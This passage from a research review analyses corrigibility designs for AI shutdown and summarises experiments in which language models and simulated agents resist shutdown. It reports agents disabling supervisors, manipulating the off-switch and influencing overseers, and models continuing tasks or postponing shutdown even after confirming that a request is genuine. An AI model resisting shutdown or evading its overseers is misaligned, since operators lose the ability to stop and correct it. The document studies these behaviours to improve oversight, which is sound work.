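Here i is the number of the run, a is the number of earlier runs with the length the agent has now chosen, k is the number of possible lengths, and m is the most the agent could collect at that length. Dividing by m removes the advantage of a long run, since a perfect short run earns as much as a perfect long one. Because λ is below 1, the first factor shrinks the reward for repeating a length. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, an agent that has chosen the long run four times gets 0.81 times the basic reward if it chooses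 the long run again and 1.23 times the basic reward if it switches. Since the agent can't remember its earlier choices, it does best by choosing a length at random and then collecting all it can.

The researchers tested the agents on 200 grids with different designs from those used in training. They measured usefulness as the share of available coins an agent collected, given the length it had chosen. Agents trained with this reward scored 0.74, compared with 0.67 and 0.64 for agents trained normally with two standard algorithms. Cullen and colleagues report improvements of 11% and 18%, although the second is nearer 17% when calculated from their printed averages. The normally trained agents did better on the training grids, so the researchers suspect that choosing randomly kept the new agents from memorising those grids. The new agents scored about 0.75 on a measure of how evenly agents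 chose between lengths, where 1 is perfectly even, while the normally trained agents scored 0.

They also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written descriptions of similar choices. In 1,000 test questions, it chose the best short option 564 times and the best long option 436 times, and never chose a worse one. A normally trained copy chose the best long option every time. Both versions therefore had perfect usefulness scores.

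Another test came closer to the shutdown problem. The model could either influence a human overseer, which raised its expected reward but reduced oversight, or leave the overseer alone, which earned more for any given length of run. The normally trained model influenced the overseer in 91% of 100 cases and the new one in 47%. This is an improvement, but an agent that followed Neutrality+ would never have influenced the overseer, and 47% is close to chance. The model may have learned to choose at random without learning when it shouldn't. Cullen and colleagues leave tests of Neutrality+ itself to future work.

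### Objections to same-length preferences

Thorstad objects that the usefulness score hides a large loss. In one of the questions Cullen and colleagues use, a short run can earn a coin worth 2 and a long run a coin worth 4. A normally trained agent always collects 4, while an agent that chooses each length half the time averages 3, yet both get perfect usefulness scores. If the long run's coin were worth 400, the second agent would still pass it up half the time. Thorstad compares this to refusing to pay tax on the grounds that, whether or not you go to jail, you will be richer for not having paid. That reasoning leaves out how refusing to pay affects your chance of going to jail.

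Cullen and colleagues accept that total coins would be closer to what people usually mean by usefulness. They chose another measure because an agent that maximised total coins would prefer longer runs, which could lead it to resist shutdown. Thornley argues that agents following Neutrality+ can still be useful in the ordinary sense. They behave roughly like a person who is certain that nothing they do affects their chance of dying. Such a person could still work hard, but wouldn't look after their health. The rule applies equally to the operator's press and a power cut, so the stock-ordering assistant wouldn't pay for a backup battery to keep itself running.

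*Corrigibility Transformation* raises a different problem: very unlikely run lengths can dominate the agent's choice. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the assistant will run for one day and a 1% chance that it will run for two. Plan X earns 10 if the assistant runs for one day and nothing if it runs for two. Plan Y earns nothing in the first case and 11 in the second. The assistant compares 10 with 11 and chooses Y, even though Y is worth 0.11 on average and X is worth 9.9. Designers could avoid this by adjusting the utility scale for each length, but they would need to know roughly which lengths were likely.

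*What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* describes how an agent might manipulate the button without changing how often people press it. Suppose the agent doesn't care whether the button is pressed, but prefers good days to bad ones when it isn't pressed. It could cause a press on some bad days and prevent one on an equal number of days that it can make good. The chance of a press stays the same and the days without one get better, but the operator no longer decides when the agent stops.

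Thornley replied in a comment on the post that resisting shutdown uses time and energy, so an agent that leaves the button alone does better at every possible length. The manipulation can create a preference where the agent had none, but it can't reverse an existing one. This is a good answer if resisting always takes time or energy. If blocking the button saved the agent a little work, the agent would block it under the same rule.

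### Ranking deference above the task

Another approach leaves later value in the calculation but gives it too little weight to matter. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) scores an agent on five objectives. From most to least important, they are deferring to the operator, preserving access to the off-switch, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The agent maximises a weighted sum of these scores, and the weights are far enough apart that the task can't outweigh deference.

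Suppose the task is worth between −50 and 50, and the weights are 203, 150, 102, 101 and 1. The agent scores +1 for waiting for the operator and −1 for acting without her, so acting alone loses 2 × 203 = 406. It could gain at most 405 elsewhere (204 on truthfulness, 101 on irreversible effects and 100 on the task), so it waits.

Nayebi proves that, in a single round, the agent always waits for the operator if it can, tells the truth and leaves the switch unchanged, whatever each of them knows and however often she makes mistakes. Waiting can mean giving up some value. In the file-deletion example from Garber and colleagues, this agent would wait even when bypassing the operator was better on average, although it could make up the loss by telling her which code it had.

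Over several rounds the ranking is weaker, because the agent adds up its scores. It might break a rule today if it expected enough tomorrow, including points for deferring tomorrow. Nayebi's theorem for this case therefore requires each safety margin, the amount by which the agent loses if it breaks a rule, to exceed

2 × B_max × γ / (1 − γ)

where B_max is the sum of the weights, with the task's weight multiplied by its largest possible value. However designers choose the weights, the smallest of Nayebi's three margins is at most a fifth of B_max. The discount factor γ must therefore be below 1/11, so the agent has to value tomorrow's reward at less than a tenth of today's. Nayebi suggests wider gaps for more patient agents, but these also raise B_max, so they can't lift the limit. An agent that impatient would hardly have resisted for the sake of later value in the first place.

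The theorem also allows for errors. Let ε_model be the largest error in the agent's learned scores, and ε_ctrl be how far its plan falls short of the best one. Over T rounds, the chance that it ever acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible is at most

(ε_ctrl + 4ε_model / (1 − γ)) × C × (1 + 1/γ + … + 1/γ^(T−1))

where C is larger when the margins only just meet the requirement. The last factor grows very quickly. With γ = 0.09 and ten rounds, it is about 2.8 billion, so the errors would have to be tiny for the bound to mean anything. Nayebi gives another bound on the gradual loss of human control, which he measures on a scale from 0 to 1. If the agent breaks no rules for 100 rounds, the chance of passing the halfway point is at most 99.9%. The single-round result is much stronger than either of these.

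Benavoli and colleagues avoid adding up scores in this way by giving the shutdown instruction strict priority, so that no amount of later value can outweigh obeying it. The drawback is that if the agent applies this ranking to probabilities, it will give up the whole task for the slightest reduction in the chance of disobeying. Benavoli and colleagues also say that such a preference is hard to learn from examples, because whether the operator prefers shutdown depends on what she has just said.

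### Paying the agent to accept correction

*Corrigibility Transformation* starts with an ordinary goal and turns it into one that accepts changes, including shutdown. It has four steps:

1. Estimate Q(s, a), the total reward the agent can expect under the original goal if it takes action a in state s.
2. Pay the agent that whole estimate at once, and make it care only about its immediate reward. It will still choose actions with good long-term results, but it no longer gains by surviving to see them.
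3. Let the agent refuse any shutdown order for free. If refusing is free, it has no reason to pay for some other way of resisting.
4. Calculate its reward as if it had refused, whether or not it does, and add a small bonus, δ, if it accepts.

The reward is therefore Q(s, a, refuse), plus δ if the agent accepts. Suppose the assistant can get on with its orders, worth 50 if nobody stops it, or first unplug its off-switch, which reduces that to 48. If δ is 1, its options are worth:

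| Action | Refuse shutdown | Accept shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Get on with the orders | 50 | 51 |
| Unplug the switch first | 48 | 49 |

The assistant carries out its orders and accepts shutdown. It still counts the value it expects to get later, but being shut down no longer reduces that value.

The paper proves that, under some conditions, an agent with the new goal accepts correction and performs as well as one with the original goal until an order arrives. The main condition is that the rest of the world doesn't treat the agent differently because of its goal. An extension covers any agents that the first one creates, by letting the first agent refuse orders given to them as well. To use the extension, designers have to know which actions create agents that would resist correction, and the paper acknowledges that these actions will be difficult to define.

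Two experiments tested the idea in small grid worlds. In one, an agent had to cross two tiles to reach a goal. Each tile had a 90% chance of shutting the agent down, one with a proper order and the other with an improper one. The agent could disable either tile by pressing a button. Across 64 training runs, agents with the transformed goal disabled the improper tile and accepted a proper shutdown 89% of the time, close to the maximum of 90%. Agents trained in the ordinary way accepted a proper shutdown 6% of the time, and a large reward for accepting raised this only to 9%.

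Another group had to obey any order they received. When only the proper tile was active, 80% of them learned to disable it first. Carey's agent, which also had to obey, took a route that avoided the button.

The other experiment rewarded agents for picking fruit. Some unripe fruit was supervised, and an agent that picked it usually triggered an order to change its goal to picking only ripe fruit. Agents that couldn't refuse the order learned to avoid the supervised fruit. Where fruit was plentiful, they picked an average of 0.33 supervised pieces, compared with 7.8 for ordinary agents, which picked it and refused the order. Agents with the transformed goal picked the supervised fruit and accepted the change in 98% of trials.

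These were small neural networks, and nobody has yet shown that the method works in a large language model. Developers would also have to let the agent refuse during training, because otherwise it can't learn what refusing would be worth.

### Who looks after the switch

Suppose the cable to the assistant's off-switch has come loose, and reconnecting it would use up 1 unit of work. A corrigible agent should repair the fault or at least report it.

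| Design | Does the agent reconnect the cable? |
|---|---|
| Off-switch game | Yes, if it expects to gain more than 1 from the operator's decisions |
| Utility indifference | No, it plans as if nobody will press |
| Causal indifference | Yes, if failing to shut down would lose it more than 1 |
| Safe interruptibility | No, its estimates leave out interruptions |
| Same-length preferences | No, it won't pay to change how long it runs |
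| Nayebi's ranked objectives | No, the formula penalises the repair |
| Corrigibility transformation | No, it gets the same bonus with a broken switch |

In the off-switch game, the assistant would make the repair because deferring to the operator gained it 2 units. An agent that no longer expects to learn from her loses that motive, and the other designs are meant for this case. Of these, only causal indifference protects the switch without relying on her judgement, because the agent has to plan for a world in which somebody presses the switch.

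Nayebi's second objective penalises any change in the probability that the switch works, so a repair loses as many points as an equal amount of damage. Designers could fix this by penalising only reductions and rewarding repairs.

The remaining designs leave the switch alone only if interfering with it would make the assistant worse off. If the assistant could gain 0.01 by reusing the cable, utility indifference, same-length preferences and the corrigibility transformation would all let it do so. *Corrigibility Transformation* therefore advises designers to ensure that disrupting the shutdown equipment leaves the agent worse off. The operator would also have to check the cable herself, though an agent that gains nothing from a broken switch has no reason to hide the fault from her.

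## Shutdown experiments with simulated agents and language models

The calculations so far describe agents that maximise expected value. Some simulated agents are built to do this, so researchers can work out when one should resist shutdown and then check whether it does. Language models are harder to predict because nobody has written down their goals as a formula. Researchers have instead given the models a task, told them to stop partway through, and counted how often they carry on.

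### A learner that can switch off its supervisor

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) studied a learner in a small simulated world where people get thirsty. The learner can work on its own task for a reward r, or bring water to someone who has asked for it for a reward R. When nobody is waiting, someone has an even chance of asking at each step, and the learner then has two steps to bring the water. If it is about to miss the deadline, a supervisor ends its run and it earns nothing more.

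Balogh then lets the learner switch the supervisor off. This takes one step, and afterwards the learner can work on its own task for ever without interruption. The best policy is to switch her off if R/r is below

γ³p / (1 − γ + γp)

where γ is the discount factor and p is the chance of a new request. With γ = 0.95 and p = 0.5, the threshold is about 0.82.

Suppose the learner's own task is worth 1 per step, and somebody has one step left to wait. If the learner disables the supervisor, it gets nothing now and 1 at every later step, which is worth 0.95/0.05 = 19. If it brings the water and keeps serving people, it gets about 18.4 when R is 0.7 and about 19.5 when R is 0.9. It therefore disables the supervisor when R is 0.7 but not when R is 0.9.

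Patience makes a large difference. With p still at 0.5, the formula gives these thresholds:

| Discount factor | Learner disables the supervisor if R/r is below |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.08 |
| 0.8 | 0.43 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 |
| 0.95 | 0.82 |
| 0.99 | 0.96 |

A very patient learner loses little value by giving up one step, so it disables the supervisor whenever serving people is worth even slightly less than its own task. The two-period condition gives the same pattern.

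The 0.82 comes from the formula. In the simulations Balogh reports, r was 6 and R was 3, a ratio of 0.5. In each version where the supervisor could end the learner's run, the learner frequently switched her off in all five runs. It almost never did so when she corrected its mistakes by bringing the water herself, although it hadn't learned to bring the water either. Balogh also gave the learner a rule against harming the people it served, but the rule didn't cover the supervisor.

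Like Russell's coffee robot, this learner has a fixed reward. The simulation confirms the arithmetic for such an agent, but it does not show how an agent would respond if the operator's decision gave it useful information.

### An unfinished list of maths problems

In a 2026 study of incomplete tasks and shutdown resistance, Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish gave thirteen leading language models a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model was told that asking for the next problem would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

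The models resisted shutdown less often when the researchers told them to comply with it. GPT-5 then resisted 0% of the time and o3 2%, but Grok 4 still resisted 72% of the time. Grok 4's rate fell only to 67% when the researchers added that it should comply even if this interfered with its task. It fell to 2% when they said that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

Thorstad finds the high initial rates unsurprising. The models had a job to do and no reason to think the shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. In terms of the off-switch game, the shutdown notice gave them no more information than a power cut would have.

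He also doubts that the study supports wider fears. He asks whether it is hard to build a capable agent that stops when carrying on would cause an existential catastrophe, and nothing in a list of maths problems could cause serious harm. Most of the resistance that remained under the clearer instructions came from one of the thirteen models. These are good reasons not to predict a catastrophe from the study. But the stock-ordering assistant couldn't cause a catastrophe either, and the study is relevant to agents like it because it shows that an unfinished task can be enough to make a model ignore a shutdown notice.

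### Making the instruction clearer

In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran a similar experiment on Gemini 2.5 Pro to find out why models resist shutdown. They used a stricter measure, counting the model as compliant only if it went straight to the step that would shut it down, without first trying to save its answers. They ran each version of the experiment 1,000 times.

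| Version | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to comply | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| No advance instruction, but shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, which the team ran 500 times on each model.

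The team read Gemini's written reasoning. Whenever it failed to comply despite the advance instruction, it wrote that it needed to complete its main task or at least avoid losing its progress. In 89% of these failures, it also wondered whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge, compared with 33% of the failures when it had no advance instruction. Sometimes it took no action because it thought that was how to accept the shutdown, and the strict measure counted this as a failure too.

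Google DeepMind's team concluded that the resistance came from unclear instructions. If the models had a strong drive to survive, threatening to replace them should have brought some resistance back, but it didn't. The team did not rule out a mild preference for staying on. They also found that the clearer instructions written by Palisade Research, the group that designed the original experiment, worked less well than their own. Whether a model obeys or resists can therefore depend on the exact wording, which an operator in a hurry may not get right.

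One reader objected that a model can obey a clear instruction and still want to stay on. It may understand that a shutdown would interfere with its goal but give the instruction more weight. One of the researchers replied that the experiment was evidence only of a model reasoning "this shutdown would stop me from doing this job", not of a model trying to preserve itself whatever its job is. The first kind of reasoning is enough for the stock-ordering assistant to resist.

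### Shutdown requests during ordinary work

Maths problems that end in a sudden shutdown are an odd situation for a model, and it may well suspect a test. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, developed a method that turns records of ordinary work into shutdown tests:

1. Take a recording of an AI agent working on a task.
2. Cut it off at some point and add a request to shut down.
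3. Give the result to the model under test, as if it had done the work so far, and see how it replies.

The model can stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse, or check the digital signature to find out whether the request came from the trusted operator. The researchers record what the model tries to do but block any further work on the task.

They tested seven models on 50 tasks from each of three collections: SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software), Terminal-Bench 2 (jobs done by typing commands) and SWE-chat (recorded sessions between developers and AI coding assistants). They used six wordings of the request and ten cut-off points per task, which made 63,000 tests in total. The table shows how often each model postponed, refused or carried on working.

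| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2 | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | under 0.1% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |

These rates are far below those in the maths experiment, but they leave out replies that contained neither a valid decision nor any further work. On Terminal-Bench 2, these made up another 20% of DeepSeek's replies and 14% of Qwen's, so DeepSeek clearly agreed to stop only 71.5% of the time.

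The signature check matters because a shutdown message might come from an attacker, in which case it says little about what the operator wants. Biyani and colleagues also ran tests without the check. On Terminal-Bench 2, the share of replies that failed to stop rose from 26% to 48% for Qwen, from 6% to 29% for Kimi and from 6% to 23% for Fable 5. For DeepSeek it fell from 28.5% to 6.7%. (The figures that Biyani and colleagues compare are different, because they count replies with no decision as non-compliance only in the tests without the check.)

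Some of the models' suspicion of shutdown requests was sensible, because such requests can be fake. When the researchers hid fake ones in files that the models read while working, Gemini obeyed 26 out of 32, Grok obeyed 15, Fable 5 obeyed one, and Qwen obeyed none. If a model can't check who sent a request, being harder to fool may also make it harder for its operator to stop.

Models from the same company can differ widely. In another test on SWE-bench, with a plain request to stop and no signature check, Anthropic's Sonnet 5 failed to stop in 44% of cases, while its Opus 5 always stopped.

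### The reasons models gave

A separate AI model sorted the non-compliant replies by the reason they gave. The most common reasons were:

| Stated reason | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2 | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.1% | 23.9% | 9.1% |
| The request looks suspicious | 7.8% | 38.6% | 20.7% |
| The task comes first | 12.0% | 22.0% | 25.8% |
| The work is nearly finished | 14.4% | 5.4% | 8.0% |
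| Agrees to stop but chooses "postpone" | 1.8% | 0% | 18.5% |

Some models kept resisting after confirming that the shutdown request was genuine. On SWE-chat, 61% of the non-compliant replies came after a successful signature check. Kimi, for example, confirmed one request and then postponed the shutdown because it had finished its repair but hadn't submitted it. In another case, Kimi received a message that it had nearly used up its budget and must stop. It treated this as a reason to hurry, writing that it needed to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

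Not every failure is resistance. As the last row of the table shows, in nearly a fifth of the SWE-chat replies the model accepted the shutdown and asked for no extra time, but chose the wrong command.

Biyani and colleagues caution that a stated reason may not be the real one. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) describes a test in which a small model chooses between "keep" and "stop" in invented shutdown scenarios. It similarly cautions that choosing "keep" does not demonstrate a self-preservation motive.

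### Three explanations

The resistance could have at least three causes. A model might pursue the goal in its instructions and treat shutdown as an obstacle. It might be trying to obey but misunderstand which instruction matters more. Or training that rewards finished work might have given it a habit of carrying on, which it follows without weighing the shutdown request at all. The explanations make different predictions:

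| Explanation | If shutdown clearly has priority | If the task is already finished | If there is more to gain later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal pursuit | Stops if obeying matters more to it than the task | Stops | Resists more |
| Unclear instructions | Stops | Stops | Little change |
| Habit of finishing | May carry on | Stops | No change |

All three explanations predict that a model will stop once it has finished its task, so Gemini's perfect record in that version doesn't help choose between them. Its response to clearer wording favours the second explanation. Grok 4 fits that explanation less well, since it resisted 67% of the time after the researchers told it to accept a shutdown even if that interfered with its task. The models that confirmed a signature and then put their task first also seem to have understood the request.

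The habit explanation best fits the replies in which the model carried on without giving a reason, which made up about half of the non-compliant replies on SWE-bench. In the tests without a signature check, 77% of the non-compliant replies never explicitly postponed or refused the shutdown. This silence is weak evidence of habit, because a model may consider the request without mentioning it. The causes may also differ between models, and a single model may have more than one.

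The predictions in the third column would best distinguish goal pursuit from the alternatives, and they also matter most for an agent that expects to do better later.

### Later value and the operator's knowledge

None of the language model studies cited here varies how well a model expects to perform later or what its operator knows about that expectation, though a few of their results come close to testing this.

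One of the six requests in ShutdownMod said that the team had cancelled the task and would not use the model's changes. A model that believed this had little to gain by finishing. This request produced the least non-compliance in all three collections. On Terminal-Bench 2 the rate was 1.1%, compared with 6.4% for a scheduled shutdown with no explanation. This matches the two-period condition, which predicts less non-compliance when a request lowers the agent's estimate of its later value.

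The wordings differed in other ways too. A request that mentioned an emergency halt by a human overseer, but not the value of the work, also produced low rates, and the lowest of all in the tests without a signature check. Models may respond to a human's involvement as much as to what they stand to lose.

Comparing cut-off points doesn't settle the matter either. On SWE-bench, non-compliance rose from 0.3% in the first tenth of a recording to 1.2% in the last. On Terminal-Bench 2 it peaked at 4.5% around the middle and fell to 1.9% at the end, and on SWE-chat it hardly changed. An agent that valued each remaining piece of work would lose most if stopped early, while one that valued only a finished job might resist most when nearly done. But position in a recording doesn't measure how much work is left, and the models' suspicion of the request also changed with the cut-off point.

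Google DeepMind's replacement test varied what would happen after the shutdown. The instructions in that version also gave shutdown precedence over everything else, which had already produced 100% compliance without any mention of a replacement. Giving the models a reason for the shutdown therefore could not have raised the rate, though Thorstad treats the test as evidence that models comply when they know the reason.

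*Beyond Mimicry* (2025) varies the length of the shutdown in its prompts. In a game, a model picks 1, 2 or 3 and gets that many points, but picking 3 also brings a period of shutdown, whose length is rated from 0 (none) to 10 (the longest imaginable). Another version replaces the shutdown with a period of human oversight. A longer shutdown could take away more of an agent's future, but the prompt describes no later work for the model to lose and no operator with a reason to switch it off.

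A more direct test could give a model the stock-ordering assistant's records, including the morning's losses, and vary how much the assistant's later orders are likely to earn. The shutdown request could come from an operator who has seen only the losses, one who has also read the assistant's forecast, or one who has information the assistant lacks. If models reason like the agents in the earlier calculations, they should resist more when expected later earnings are higher, and less when they know the operator is better informed.

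### Whether language models maximise expected utility

Language models may not reason this way at all. Thorstad cites work by the philosopher Adam Bales that challenges representing AI systems as goal-maximisers. Thorstad adds that even a maximising system may have many goals, including respect for people's wishes. Staying on could help with one of those goals but be worse for the goals as a whole.

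An agent might also care about obeying a request for its own sake. Thornley's theorem assumes otherwise, but Thorstad replies that an agent that respects people's wishes would mind interfering with its button, at least after somebody had asked it to shut down. One could add this to the two-period condition by letting h stand for the value the agent places on obeying. An agent that can pause then resists only if

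d × E[U2 | press] > c + h

If the assistant expects to make 50 and loses nothing by resisting, it will still shut down if h is above 50. An instruction to put shutdown before everything else may work by raising h, without changing what the model expects from its future.

This makes the theory more realistic but harder to test, because researchers could fit almost any result after the fact by choosing a suitable h for each model and instruction. To test it properly, they would have to estimate h in one experiment and use it to predict the results of another.

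The models' responses to different wordings are hard to explain with a single set of preferences. On SWE-chat, Qwen failed to comply with 18.2% of plain requests to stop and 5.6% of requests that cited a production emergency. Kimi complied with all the plain requests but failed to comply with 7.4% of the emergency ones. Both requests carried the operator's signature and interrupted the same tasks at the same points. Kimi may have found the emergency message less believable, as many non-compliant replies to it questioned whether it was genuine. But nothing in the message suggested that the unfinished work was worth more. However, when Barkan and colleagues offered models paid contracts, the models' choices roughly made sense given their forecasts of success, so models can behave somewhat like expected-utility maximisers when the payoffs are explicit.

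Training may also change how closely language models fit the theory. The reader who objected to Google DeepMind's interpretation expects models to reason more about what helps them reach their goals as developers train them with rewards on longer tasks. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* cites a 2023 study by Ethan Perez and colleagues, in which models expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown after more training on human feedback. That study used questionnaires, so it measured what models said about shutdown, not how they would act partway through a task.
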